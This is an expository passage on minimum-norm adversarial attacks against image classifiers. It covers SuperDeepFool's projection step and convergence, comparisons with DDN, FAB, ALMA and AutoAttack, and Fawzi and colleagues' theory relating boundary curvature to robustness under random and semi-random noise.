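Some of SparseFool's extra pixels would remain even with a perfectly flat boundary, because the smallest ℓ1 norm doesn't always mean the fewest pixels. Suppose the image is (0.9, 0.5), with the gradient difference (4, 3) as before and a gap of 1.4. SparseFool raises the first pixel by 0.1, to its maximum of 1, and the second by 0.333. Raising only the second pixel, by 0.467, would also reach the boundary, though with a slightly larger ℓ1 norm of 0.467 instead of 0.433.

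## SuperDeepFool: correcting the direction as well as the length

A line search shortens a perturbation but leaves its direction unchanged. SuperDeepFool, which Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2024, also changes the direction. It alternates DeepFool with a step that turns the perturbation perpendicular to the boundary.

### The two conditions for a minimal perturbation

A minimal perturbation ends on the decision boundary and is perpendicular to it there, but a perturbation can meet both conditions without being minimal. If the boundary is a circle of radius 1 and the image is 2 units from its centre, the line through the image and the centre meets the circle at right angles twice, at distances of 1 and 3 from the image.

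For two classes, let f be the difference between their logits, so that the gradient of f is perpendicular to the boundary. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between each perturbation r and the gradient at x₀ + r, which is 1 when r meets the boundary at a right angle. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool's mean cosine was 0.89 for LeNet but only 0.14 for ResNet-18 and 0.21 for WRN-28-10, a wider residual network. SuperDeepFool's means on the same networks were 0.92, 0.72 and 0.80. A cosine of 0.14 is 82 degrees from perpendicular, so DeepFool's perturbations on ResNet-18 typically ended almost parallel to the local boundary. SuperDeepFool's 0.72 is still 44 degrees from perpendicular.

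DeepFool's perturbations are not as excessively long as the cosines suggest. If the boundary were flat, a perturbation with a cosine of 0.21 would be nearly five times as long as the shortest one. On the standard WRN-28-10, DeepFool's distances were only two to three times SuperDeepFool's. The gradient at the endpoint must therefore differ from the boundary's overall direction, perhaps because the boundary bends or the endpoint lies past it.

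### Deriving the projection step

Let x̃ be the point that DeepFool finds and w = ∇f(x̃) the gradient there. The tangent plane at x̃ consists of the points z with w·(z − x̃) = 0. If x̃ lies on the boundary, this is the boundary's own tangent plane. The shortest path from the original image x₀ to the plane runs along w, so it ends at a point x₀ + tw. Inserting this point into the equation of the plane gives

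w·(x₀ + tw − x̃) = 0, and so t = w·(x̃ − x₀)/‖w‖².

The foot of the perpendicular from the original image is therefore

x = x₀ + [w·(x̃ − x₀)/‖w‖²] w,

which is exactly SuperDeepFool's projection step. If θ is the angle between the old perturbation and w, the new perturbation is cos θ times as long. The projection never lengthens a perturbation, but it can take the image back across the boundary or leave it short of it.

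Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also derive the formula another way. They look for the r that maximizes the cosine between r and ∇f(x₀ + r), and observe that projecting such an r onto the gradient leaves it unchanged. They prove that repeating the projection either aligns r with the gradient or shrinks r to zero. But alignment alone doesn't determine the length of r. For a linear f, every multiple of w is aligned, whether or not it reaches the boundary. SuperDeepFool therefore needs DeepFool to find the boundary and the projection to correct the direction.

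### A family of attacks

The notation SDF(m, n) stands for m DeepFool steps followed by n projections, repeated until the label changes. In SDF(∞, 1), DeepFool runs until it changes the label, and a single projection follows. This is the version that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues call SuperDeepFool in their main experiments. For an image x₀ with label a and any number of classes, it repeats four operations:

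1. Run DeepFool from the current point to find x̃, with a new label b.
2. Compute w = ∇f_b(x̃) − ∇f_a(x̃).
3. Replace the current point by x₀ + [w·(x̃ − x₀)/‖w‖²] w.
4. Stop if the label is no longer a. Otherwise continue from the new point.

SparseFool uses nearly the same loop, except that it solves an ℓ1 problem from the current point, while SuperDeepFool starts every projection from the original image.

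The table compares the variants. The norms and gradient counts come from a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Median ℓ2 norm | Gradients | Cosine, ResNet-18 | Cosine, WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.15 | 14 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| SDF(1, 1) | 0.13 | 22 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| SDF(1, 3) | 0.14 | 26 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| SDF(3, 1) | 0.11 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| SDF(∞, 1) | 0.10 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

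Three projections in a row did slightly worse than one. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues speculate that repeated projections undo DeepFool's progress, since each one shortens the perturbation. This explanation fits the better results of the versions that take several DeepFool steps before each projection.

### Two corrections on the ellipse

On the ellipse x² + 4y² = 4, DeepFool goes from (2, 1) to about (1.727, 0.504), a distance of 0.566. Half the gradient there is (1.727, 2.016). Projecting the perturbation (−0.273, −0.496) onto this direction gives (−0.360, −0.421), which leads to (1.640, 0.579). The nearest boundary point is 0.558 from the start, so this point, at 0.554, can't have crossed the boundary. A second run of DeepFool from there reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.559 from the start.

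| Point found | Distance | Direction | Error in direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool alone | 0.5660 | 61.2° | +8.1° |
| After one projection and a second run | 0.5594 | 49.5° | −3.6° |
| After two projections and a third run | 0.5580 | 54.6° | +1.5° |
| Nearest boundary point | 0.5578 | 53.1° | 0 |

One projection removes about four fifths of DeepFool's excess length. The direction overshoots each time, but by less than before.

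### When the correction makes the direction worse

The following derivation, which is not in the SuperDeepFool paper, explains these figures and gives a condition for convergence. The nearest boundary point is at the origin, and the image is directly above it at height d. In two dimensions, a smooth boundary near the origin has height −κu²/2 at a sideways distance u, where κ is its curvature, taken as positive if the boundary bulges towards the image.

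Suppose DeepFool ends on the boundary at a small sideways distance u from the nearest point. The perpendicular to the boundary there leans by an angle of about κu. The projection starts from the image and follows this leaning direction downwards for a distance of about d, so it lands at a sideways distance of about −κdu. The gap between that point and the boundary is proportional to u², so the next DeepFool run barely moves it sideways. One round therefore changes the error from

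u to −κd·u.

The direction error shrinks if κd is below 1 and grows if κd is above 1. The excess length is proportional to u², so each round multiplies the excess by about (κd)².

On the ellipse, the curvature κ at the nearest point is 0.751 and the distance d is 0.558, so κd is 0.42. The errors in the table change sign each time and shrink to 0.45 and 0.41 of their previous size, which matches the derivation.

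The condition fails when the search starts further away, at (4, 2), where the nearest point on the same ellipse is 2.691 away and κd is about 3.3. DeepFool's first run finds a distance of 2.828. The next three rounds give 2.795, 2.834 and 2.786, and the direction alternates between about 45 and 30 degrees, on either side of the correct 37.6 degrees. Keeping the shortest of these perturbations would still improve on DeepFool, but further rounds wouldn't bring the search to the nearest point.

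If the boundary curves around the image instead, κ is negative and the error keeps its sign. The product can't exceed 1 in size here, because if it did, the point at the origin would no longer be the boundary point nearest the image.

On a standard CIFAR-10 network, where a typical distance is 0.1, the corrections diverge only if the boundary bulges towards the image with a radius of less than 0.1. On a robust network with a distance of 1, a radius of less than 1 is enough. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues justify their approach by the small mean curvature of decision boundaries near data, but a small mean isn't sufficient. A boundary in n dimensions has n − 1 principal curvatures in perpendicular directions, each with its own multiplier, and the mean curvature can be close to zero even when a few of them are large.

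FAB makes a weaker form of the same correction, because it gives the projection of the original image a weight α of at most 10%. If we ignore FAB's backward step, the multiplier becomes 1 − α(1 + κd). With α = 0.1, the search would be stable up to κd = 19, but at κd = 0.42 each round would remove only 14% of the direction error. SuperDeepFool's full correction is therefore faster when the boundary is nearly flat, but FAB's stays stable on more curved boundaries.

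### When the search stops

The printed loop tests the label after the projection but never checks the angle, so whether it makes one correction or many depends on which way the boundary curves.

From a starting point outside the ellipse, DeepFool has to reach a convex region, which lies entirely on the far side of any of its tangent planes. If DeepFool ends exactly on the boundary, the projected point therefore keeps its original label, and in exact arithmetic the loop would never stop. An implementation needs a margin that pushes points across the boundary, or a limit on the number of rounds. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues used a limit of six rounds for adversarial training and ten for tests with AutoAttack. If the search reaches its limit, the last projected point may still have the original label, so the implementation should return the last point found by DeepFool instead.

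From (1, 0.5), inside the ellipse, the loop stops after one DeepFool step and one projection. The DeepFool step ends at (1.2, 0.9), well past the boundary. The projection moves this point to (1.14, 0.92), which is also past the boundary, so the loop ends with a distance of 0.443. Without a line search, this would be only a slight improvement on DeepFool's 0.447. But the direction is now almost perfect, so a line search reduces the distance to 0.350, which matches the true distance to three decimal places.

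Stopping as soon as the label changes may also explain why SuperDeepFool's mean cosine is only 0.72 on ResNet-18. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues point out that users of FMN and ALMA can choose how many gradients to compute, while DeepFool and SuperDeepFool typically stop once the label changes. They report that SuperDeepFool needs fewer than five or six rounds.

### Comparisons with other minimum-norm attacks

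Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared SuperDeepFool with DDN, FAB, FMN and ALMA, an attack that uses a penalty to enforce the change of label and adjusts the penalty's weight during the search. The table gives median ℓ2 norms, with the average number of gradient computations per image in brackets. A dash means they give no figure.

| Network | DeepFool | DDN | FAB | FMN | ALMA | SuperDeepFool |
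|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, robust | 5.31 (43) | 1.46 (1,000) | 3.34 (10,000) | 1.34 (1,000) | 1.26 (1,000) | 1.37 (52) |
| MNIST, standard | – | 1.36 (1,000) | 1.36 (10,000) | 1.37 (1,000) | 1.34 (1,000) | 1.34 (67) |
| CIFAR-10, standard WRN-28-10 | 0.26 (14) | 0.13 (100) | 0.11 (100) | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (100) | 0.09 (25) |
| CIFAR-10, robust ResNet-18 | – | 0.73 (100) | 0.77 (210) | 0.81 (100) | 0.68 (100) | 0.65 (46) |
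| CIFAR-10, Vision Transformer | 0.29 (19) | 0.14 (100) | 0.14 (100) | 0.15 (100) | 0.12 (100) | 0.10 (32) |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 0.31 (23) | 0.17 (1,000) | 0.10 (900) | 0.10 (1,000) | 0.10 (100) | 0.09 (37) |
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-50 | 1.36 (34) | 1.10 (1,000) | 0.81 (900) | 0.82 (1,000) | 0.85 (100) | 0.80 (49) |

SuperDeepFool does much better than DeepFool on every network with results for both, and it uses at most 15 more gradients per image. Its lead over the best other attack is much smaller. Both ImageNet leads are 0.01, and the paper gives no error bars.

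SuperDeepFool's advantage in computation is clearer. On the standard WRN-28-10, it took 0.48 seconds, while DDN, FAB, FMN and ALMA took 1.42 to 2.33 seconds. Carlini and Wagner's attack took 735 seconds and about 90,000 gradient computations, and its perturbations had a median norm of 0.12.

On the robust MNIST network, ALMA's median norm was 8% smaller than SuperDeepFool's, but it needed about 19 times as many gradients. When ALMA ran for 100 iterations instead of 1,000, its median norm was four times as large. FMN's median was also slightly smaller than SuperDeepFool's, but FMN failed on 11% of images, while ALMA and SuperDeepFool fooled the network on all of them. DeepFool succeeded on 93.4% of images, and Carlini and Wagner's attack on only 4.6%.

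SuperDeepFool "consistently" finds smaller perturbations, according to the paper's conclusion, but the appendix contains more exceptions. Without a line search, the perturbation figures for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network were 0.71 for ALMA, 0.73 for DDN and 0.76 for SuperDeepFool. On another, SuperDeepFool had the largest figure of the five attacks, at 1.09, while the other four ranged from 1.04 to 1.08.

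The comparison on CIFAR-10 may also disadvantage the other attacks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues say they ran DDN, FAB, FMN and ALMA with budgets of 100 and 1,000 iterations and reported the best performance, yet most CIFAR-10 entries list only 100 gradients. More iterations might have found smaller perturbations, as they did for ALMA on MNIST. The gradient counts aren't entirely consistent. On MNIST, 1,000 iterations of FAB count as 10,000 gradients, one per class in each iteration. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, FAB's entry is 100, which would be only ten iterations by the same count.

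A weak attack can distort a comparison between networks. In another experiment, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps the largest value in each small patch. DeepFool's median distance rose from 0.40 without pooling to 0.90 with it, so by this measure pooling more than doubled the network's robustness. SuperDeepFool's median rose only from 0.16 to 0.21, and ALMA's from 0.19 to 0.23. DeepFool exaggerated the size of the effect, but the effect seems real, since robust accuracy under AutoAttack also rose, from 1.1% to 17.2% at a small budget.

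### AutoAttack++

A fast minimum-norm attack can also speed up a fixed-budget evaluation. AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues identified the targeted version of projected gradient descent as the slowest part. They replaced it with SuperDeepFool in AutoAttack++. If a perturbation is longer than the budget ε, AutoAttack++ shortens it to length ε and checks whether it still changes the label.

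They tested six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with ε = 0.5 in ℓ2. The table gives robust accuracy, with gradient counts in brackets. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | AutoAttack++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95.7% | 82.3% (1,259) | 82.1% (600) |
| B | 90.3% | 76.1% (1,469) | 76.1% (668) |
| C | 89.4% | 63.4% (1,240) | 62.2% (432) |
| D | 88.6% | 67.6% (934) | 68.4% (715) |
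| E | 89.1% | 66.4% (846) | 62.5% (614) |
| F | 88.0% | 67.6% (721) | 63.4% (511) |

AutoAttack++ used 23% to 65% fewer gradients. It was weaker on model D, where it overestimated robust accuracy by at least 0.8 percentage points, and about four points stronger on models E and F. The four-point gain is surprising because Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also compared SuperDeepFool directly with the attack it replaced, on 1,000 images, and the two fooled the network on the same images except for a handful. A four-point difference would be about 40 images. The direct comparison may have used another model, but they don't say which model they used.

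The paper also describes a safer variant that keeps all four original attacks and runs SuperDeepFool first, so the slower attacks run only on the images where it fails. Adding a fifth attack can't make the evaluation weaker, apart from random variation between runs. This variant was up to twice as fast as AutoAttack, while the version that drops an attack was up to three times as fast. For a published robustness figure, the safer variant seems worth the extra time.

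### Other norms, chosen targets and training

For ℓ∞, SuperDeepFool needs the point on the tangent plane that is closest to x₀ in that norm. This changes the projection to

x = x₀ + [w·(x̃ − x₀)/‖w‖₁] sign(w).

On two robust CIFAR-10 networks, this version found median ℓ∞ distances of 0.019 and 0.027, compared with 0.024 and 0.035 for FMN and 0.031 and 0.043 for DeepFool. SuperDeepFool needed 33 and 46 gradients, while FMN used 100.

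A targeted version uses targeted DeepFool for the search and the target's logit for the projection. On a standard WRN-28-10, it reached the target class for 98.2% of 1,000 images, with a median perturbation norm of 0.22. DDN succeeded on every image with a median of 0.25, and FMN succeeded on 96.2% with a median of 0.24. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues don't know why some searches fail to converge. Some may get stuck in the region of a third class, as targeted DeepFool can.

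They also used SuperDeepFool for adversarial training. They trained a WRN-28-10 on clean CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs, then on SuperDeepFool's perturbations for another 60, and compared it with a published network trained on DDN's perturbations. Accuracy on clean images was 90.8%, compared with 89.0% for the DDN network. The median perturbation SuperDeepFool found had size 1.01 for the network trained with SuperDeepFool and 0.73 for the DDN network. Under ℓ2 AutoAttack, their robust accuracy differed less at ε = 0.5 (68.1% versus 67.5%) than at ε = 0.4 (79.7% versus 73%). Under ℓ∞ AutoAttack with ε = 8/255, it was 38.1% versus 29.6%. The network trained with SuperDeepFool also had lower curvature with respect to the input.

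### What the attack doesn't guarantee

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues give convergence results for the DeepFool steps and the projection separately, but not for the algorithm that alternates them. They also quote a theorem that the gradient near the boundary points in almost the same direction as the gradient at the nearest boundary point. For any permitted angle between the two gradients, there is a distance from the boundary within which they stay that close, but the theorem doesn't give it. The alternating search from (4, 2) shows that convergence of the two parts isn't enough, even for a smooth convex boundary.

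Gradient masking also limits SuperDeepFool. The attack uses gradients to find the boundary and to correct the direction, so misleading gradients can affect both steps. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues acknowledge that users would have to adapt the attack to defences that mask gradients, and that this is harder for attacks based on geometry than for those based on a loss, where a user can replace the loss function.

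### Independent tests

AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, is the natural source for an independent comparison. It limits every attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image and records the shortest successful perturbation found, even if the attack returns a later one.

Its optimality score compares average distances. Let ρ be the clean accuracy, and let ε₀ be the largest distance in the composite of the best results. Let D be an attack's average distance, counting misclassified images as zero and any distance above ε₀ as ε₀. With D* as the average for the composite, the score is

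(ρε₀ − D)/(ρε₀ − D*).

For example, with ρ = 1, ε₀ = 1 and D* = 0.3, an attack with an average distance of 0.4 scores 0.6/0.7 = 86%. An attack that never finds a perturbation smaller than ε₀ scores zero, even if it changes every label.

AttackBench didn't test SuperDeepFool, so its results neither confirm nor contradict the claims made for that attack. Its results for related and competing attacks are still useful. The table gives their ℓ2 scores on the five CIFAR-10 networks. APGD is AutoAttack's version of projected gradient descent, which AttackBench repeats at different budgets.

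| Network | DeepFool | FAB | DDN | ALMA | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard WRN-28-10 | 67% | 97% | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Certified defence | 58% | 86% | 89% | 83% | 81% |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 27% | 97% | 98% | 63% | 97% |
| Defence that masks gradients | 1% | 1% | 83% | 38% | 93% |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 50% | 96% | 97% | 98% | 96% |

In AttackBench, DDN scores within one percentage point of ALMA on the standard network, whereas Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report median norms of 0.13 for DDN and 0.10 for ALMA on a standard network of the same design. The attacks in their table ran for 100 steps, about a tenth of the number AttackBench allowed, which may explain part of the gap. In AttackBench, ALMA was the best of these five attacks on two networks but did badly on two others. SuperDeepFool's lead on a few networks may therefore not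 carry over to different defences.

DeepFool and FAB both scored about 1% against the gradient-masking defence, although DeepFool eventually changed the label of every image. Both calculate their step size from the logit gap and the gradient, so an unusually small gradient leads to a very long step. Cinà and colleagues found that almost all the top-ranked attacks avoid this by normalizing the gradient and setting the step size separately, usually with smaller steps towards the end. SuperDeepFool uses DeepFool's steps, so it would probably share the weakness, though later projections might shorten some perturbations.

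An attack's implementation can matter as much as the choice of attack. In ℓ1, the original version of APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the version in ART, another attack library, scored about 26%. ART's default of five random starts used up the budget before the search could try smaller perturbations. Cinà and colleagues also found that Torchattacks' version of DeepFool can crash on a batch of images because it indexes the classes incorrectly.

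*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the benchmark and names DDN and APGD among the attacks that performed best across both datasets. It covers the same implementations and doesn't mention SuperDeepFool. But *Adversarial Library* (2025), one of the collections AttackBench draws on, added an implementation of SuperDeepFool in February 2025. AttackBench can add a new attack without rerunning the old ones. If SuperDeepFool found shorter perturbations than the current composite, the scores of the existing attacks would fall.

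## How boundary curvature links random noise to adversarial perturbations

DeepFool and its successors search for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest. In almost every other direction, the boundary is much further away. Most networks, like the MNIST network of Szegedy and colleagues, tolerate far more random noise than adversarial noise, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note. In a space with many dimensions, a flat boundary is enough to explain this difference. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that the explanation also holds for boundaries with little curvature.

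### Random directions and a flat boundary

Research on random noise usually writes d instead of n for the number of pixel values. Let Δ be the distance from an image to a flat boundary, and let u be the unit vector perpendicular to that boundary. A perturbation of length t along another unit vector v moves the image only t(u·v) towards the boundary. If v and its opposite both count, the perturbation reaches the boundary when

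t = Δ / |u·v|.

Suppose v is random, with all directions equally likely. Its squared components along any d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d. Since u can be one of the axes, |u·v| is typically about 1/√d, so the random perturbation has to be about √d times as long as the minimal one. Fawzi (2015) had already derived this factor for linear classifiers in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*.

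A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has d = 150,528, so √d ≈ 388. DeepFool's average perturbation for GoogLeNet was 0.19% of the image's length. If the boundary were flat, random noise would have to be about √d times as long as that perturbation, or about 74% of the image's length, to have the same effect.

The perturbation length required to reach the boundary varies a lot with direction. In high dimensions, √d(u·v) is approximately standard normal, so for half of all directions the required length is more than 1.48√dΔ, where Δ is the minimal length. For the middle 90% of directions, it is between 0.51√dΔ and 16√dΔ.

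Fawzi and colleagues also studied a mixture of random and adversarial noise, which they call semi-random. They choose m random directions, which span a subspace S, and find the smallest label-changing perturbation r_S within S. Let Pu be the projection of u onto S. For any r in S, u·r equals (Pu)·r, so the two-class formula for the minimal perturbation still applies with Pu in place of u, and the length becomes Δ/‖Pu‖. The squared length of Pu is a sum of m squared components and averages m/d, so the smallest perturbation in S is about √(d/m) times as long as the minimal one.

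With m = 1 this is random noise, and with m = d it is an ordinary adversarial perturbation. Because of the square root, controlling even a small fraction of the dimensions helps an attacker a great deal. If the attacker controls 1% of them (m = d/100), the perturbation is only ten times as long as the minimal one.

To make "about" precise, Fawzi and colleagues choose a small number δ that controls the probability of failure. For a linear classifier with c classes, they prove that

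√ζ₁ · √(d/m) · Δ ≤ ‖r_S‖ ≤ √ζ₂ · √(d/m) · Δ

with probability above 1 − 2(c + 1)δ, where

ζ₁ = 1 / (1 + 2√(ln(1/δ)/m) + 2 ln(1/δ)/m),

ζ₂ = 1 / max(δ^(2/m)/e, 1 − √(2(1 − δ^(2/m)))).

Neither constant depends on d. With δ = 0.05, both lie between 0.8 and 1.3 once m reaches 250, but they are much further apart when m is small.

### Curvature as the size of a ball

Fawzi and colleagues measure the curvature of a decision boundary by fitting balls against it. At each point p on the boundary between two classes, they find the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary at p and lies entirely in that side's class region, then keep the smaller of the two radii. R is the smallest such radius over all boundary points, and the curvature is κ = 1/R.

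A plane has κ = 0, because balls of any size fit on both sides. A sphere of radius R has κ = 1/R, and so does a boundary made of several such spheres if they are far enough apart.

The definition captures more than local bending. If one class occupies the slab between two parallel planes a distance w apart, the largest ball that fits in the slab has radius w/2, so κ = 2/w even though both planes are flat. The definition has to include such cases because large random noise could cross the slab and come out on the other side.

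The definition of curvature applies to each pair of classes separately. The boundary of a region with several neighbours has corners where two pairwise boundaries meet. No ball fits into a corner, so the curvature of the whole boundary would be infinite even for a linear classifier. The definition also assumes that the boundary is smooth, but the boundary of a piecewise linear network has creases.

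### The theorem for curved boundaries

For two classes, Theorem 2 of Fawzi and colleagues uses the quantity

K = κΔ · ζ₂ · d/m.

If K ≤ 0.2, then with probability above 1 − 4δ

(1 − 0.625K) √ζ₁ √(d/m) ≤ ‖r_S‖/Δ ≤ (1 + 2.25K) √ζ₂ √(d/m).

With κ = 0 this becomes the linear result.

K measures how far the boundary curves away from its tangent plane over the length of the noise, relative to the distance to the image. At a sideways distance t from the point of contact, a sphere of radius R is about t²/(2R) from its tangent plane. The semi-random perturbation has a length t of about √(d/m)Δ, so K is roughly t²/(RΔ), or twice this gap divided by Δ. The condition K ≤ 0.2 therefore allows a gap of up to about a tenth of the distance to the image.

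Corollary 1 extends the theorem to c classes. It leaves out classes whose boundary is at least 1.45√ζ₂√(d/m)Δ from the image, since they are too far away to affect the result. If K ≤ 0.2 for every remaining class, with that class's own curvature and distance, then

0.875 √ζ₁ √(d/m) ≤ ‖r_S‖/Δ ≤ 1.45 √ζ₂ √(d/m)

with probability above 1 − 4(c + 2)δ. The factors 0.875 and 1.45 come from setting K = 0.2 in the two-class theorem.

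### How the proof works

The proof compares the real boundary with two balls of radius R that touch it at x*, the boundary point nearest to the image.

For the upper bound, the ball lies on the far side of the boundary. Any perturbation that enters the ball changes the label, so within S the boundary is no farther away than the ball. The linear result gives the distance to the tangent plane at x*. If the shortest path to that plane within S makes an angle θ with the perpendicular, its length is Δ/cos θ, and 1/cos²θ is at most ζ₂d/m with high probability.

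The remaining problem is two-dimensional. In the plane that contains this path and the perpendicular, the ball is a circle, and the path must continue slightly past the tangent line to reach the circle. Fawzi and colleagues solve the quadratic equation for the intersection and find that the extra length is at most 2.25κΔ tan²θ times the original length. Since tan²θ is also at most ζ₂d/m, the extra length is at most 2.25K times the original.

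A path misses the circle if it slants so much that tan²θ exceeds about 0.5/(κΔ). The theorem's condition keeps tan²θ below 0.2/(κΔ).

For the lower bound, the ball lies on the image's side of the boundary, so no perturbation that stays inside it can change the label. Within S, the shortest path out of the ball has the same direction as the shortest path to the tangent plane. A similar calculation shows that the path out of the ball is shorter than the path to the plane by at most a fraction 0.625K.

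### A test on four networks

Fawzi and colleagues tested the √(d/m) rule on two small LeNet networks and two ImageNet networks, VGG-F and VGG-19. For each network they took 1,000 images, drew a new random subspace for each image, and measured the distance to the boundary within the subspace and in the full space. The table shows the average ratio of the subspace distance to the full-space distance, divided by √(d/m), which should be 1 if the rule holds.

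| Network | m/d = 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/36 | 1/64 | 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

Even a perfectly flat boundary wouldn't give exactly 1, because the average of 1/‖Pu‖ is slightly larger than √(d/m). The values below for a flat boundary are for two classes and m/d = 1/100. They follow from the distribution of ‖Pu‖ and aren't in the paper. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

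| Network | m | Measured | Flat boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 8 | 1.05 ± 0.34 | 1.11 ± 0.32 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 31 | 1.10 ± 0.19 | 1.02 ± 0.13 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1,505 | 1.04 ± 0.06 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1,505 | 1.04 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |

On MNIST, almost all of the variation between images comes from the random choice of subspace. The average is a little lower than for a flat boundary, perhaps because a perturbation can cross into any of nine other classes. On the other three networks, the average and the spread are both larger than a flat boundary would produce. The deviations are small, but 1,000 images per network are enough to show that they are real.

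The full-space and subspace distances both came from a search similar to DeepFool's, so they are upper bounds. If the search overestimates both by the same factor, the ratio is still correct, but there is some reason to doubt that it does. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, SuperDeepFool found perturbations less than half as long as DeepFool's. If the full-space distances here were twice the true ones and the subspace distances were exact, the true ratios would be near 2. However, the search goes up to ten times as far within the subspace, and DeepFool's relative error tends to grow with distance. That would raise the measured ratio and might explain why it exceeds 1 by a few per cent. Using a stronger attack in both spaces could separate these effects.

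The table also leaves out purely random noise, where m = 1, and subspaces nearly that small. An average would not be useful for m = 1, because directions almost parallel to a flat boundary need such long perturbations that the theoretical mean is infinite. Fawzi and colleagues illustrate random noise with one image of a cauliflower, which VGG-F labels an artichoke after each of three perturbations. The random perturbation is clearly visible, but the one from a ten-dimensional random subspace is much harder to see.

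Another demonstration used a subspace built from shifted and scaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", with d/m = 228. Adding a combination of these words, too faint to see, made a network label the image a pineapple. The example suggests that the rule can hold for subspaces with some structure, since this one isn't random in the theorem's sense.

### What the theorem guarantees for random noise

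For an ImageNet classifier with c = 1,000, the corollary holds with 95% probability when 4 × 1,002 × δ = 0.05, so δ is about 0.0000125. Inserting this value and d = 150,528 gives the following results, all as multiples of Δ.

| | m = 1 | m = 1,505 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate √(d/m) | 388 | 10 |
| Guaranteed minimum | 62 | 8 |
| Guaranteed maximum | 74 million | 16 |
| Smallest permitted radius R | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 600 |

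For a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the guarantee places the perturbation at 8 to 16 times the length of the minimal one. For random noise, the upper bound is too loose to be of much use. If Δ were 0.1, it would allow a perturbation thousands of times longer than the diagonal of the pixel box.

Part of this weakness comes from the proof. At m = 1, ζ₂ equals e/δ², so a tiny δ makes it very large. The proof applies the same δ to all thousand classes, although an upper bound requires only the nearest class. For a flat boundary, 95% of random directions reach the nearest class within a distance of 16√d · Δ, or about 6,200Δ.

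The lower bound is more useful, since it says that random noise has to be at least 62 times as long as the minimal perturbation. Formally it depends on the same impossible curvature condition, because ζ₂ appears in K. But that condition is much stricter than a lower bound requires, as a direct calculation with the ball on the image's side shows. Consider noise of length sΔ whose component towards the boundary is q/√d of its length. Apart from terms of size Δ/R, it stays inside the ball if

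s²Δ/R + 2sq/√d < 2.

A standard normal variable exceeds 4.06 in absolute value with probability 1 in 20,000, so q = 4.06 covers a thousand classes with 95% probability. With s = 62, the condition becomes R > 5,500Δ instead of R > 10¹⁶Δ.

Even a radius of 5,500Δ is a demanding requirement, and probably stricter than random noise needs. The ball has to fit in every direction, so the most sharply curved direction determines its radius. Random noise spreads almost equally over all directions. Near x*, the boundary departs from its tangent plane by half the sum of κᵢtᵢ², where κᵢ are the principal curvatures and tᵢ are the components of the noise along the corresponding directions. For random noise of length t, each tᵢ² is about t²/d, so the sum is about t² times the mean of the κᵢ. If 100 directions out of 150,527 had the same curvature and the rest had none, the mean would be only about 1/1,500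 of that curvature, while R would depend on its full value. The √d rule can therefore hold even if the boundary bends sharply in a few directions.

For the same reason, the experiment can't show that κ is small. The theorem proves only that low curvature is sufficient for the √(d/m) ratio. Fawzi and colleagues didn't measure κ, which they say is difficult to approximate in high dimensions. Instead, they plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundary for three networks, with each slice spanned by the minimal perturbation and one random direction. The boundary looked nearly flat except where two pairwise boundaries met. For one network, the curvature in the slice was low enough to satisfy the corollary's condition for m as small as d/1,000, though they acknowledge that this isn't the curvature the theorem uses.

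A slice along a random direction shows roughly the mean curvature, so it would miss a few strongly curved directions. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show slices of a single network near one image that range from flat to highly curved, depending on the directions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) later measured the curvature directly and found more in adversarial subspaces than in random ones.

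### Uniform and Gaussian noise

Real noise isn't usually a random direction with an adjustable length. Rounding pixel values to fewer levels, for example, adds an error of limited size to every pixel. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the theory to Gaussian noise and noise drawn uniformly from an ℓp ball. It defines a classifier's robustness to noise as the smallest scale at which the noise changes the label with a chosen probability ε.

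For a linear classifier with weights w, the ratio between this scale and the minimal ℓp perturbation is, up to constants that depend on ε,

d^(1/p) · ‖w‖_q / ‖w‖₂, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

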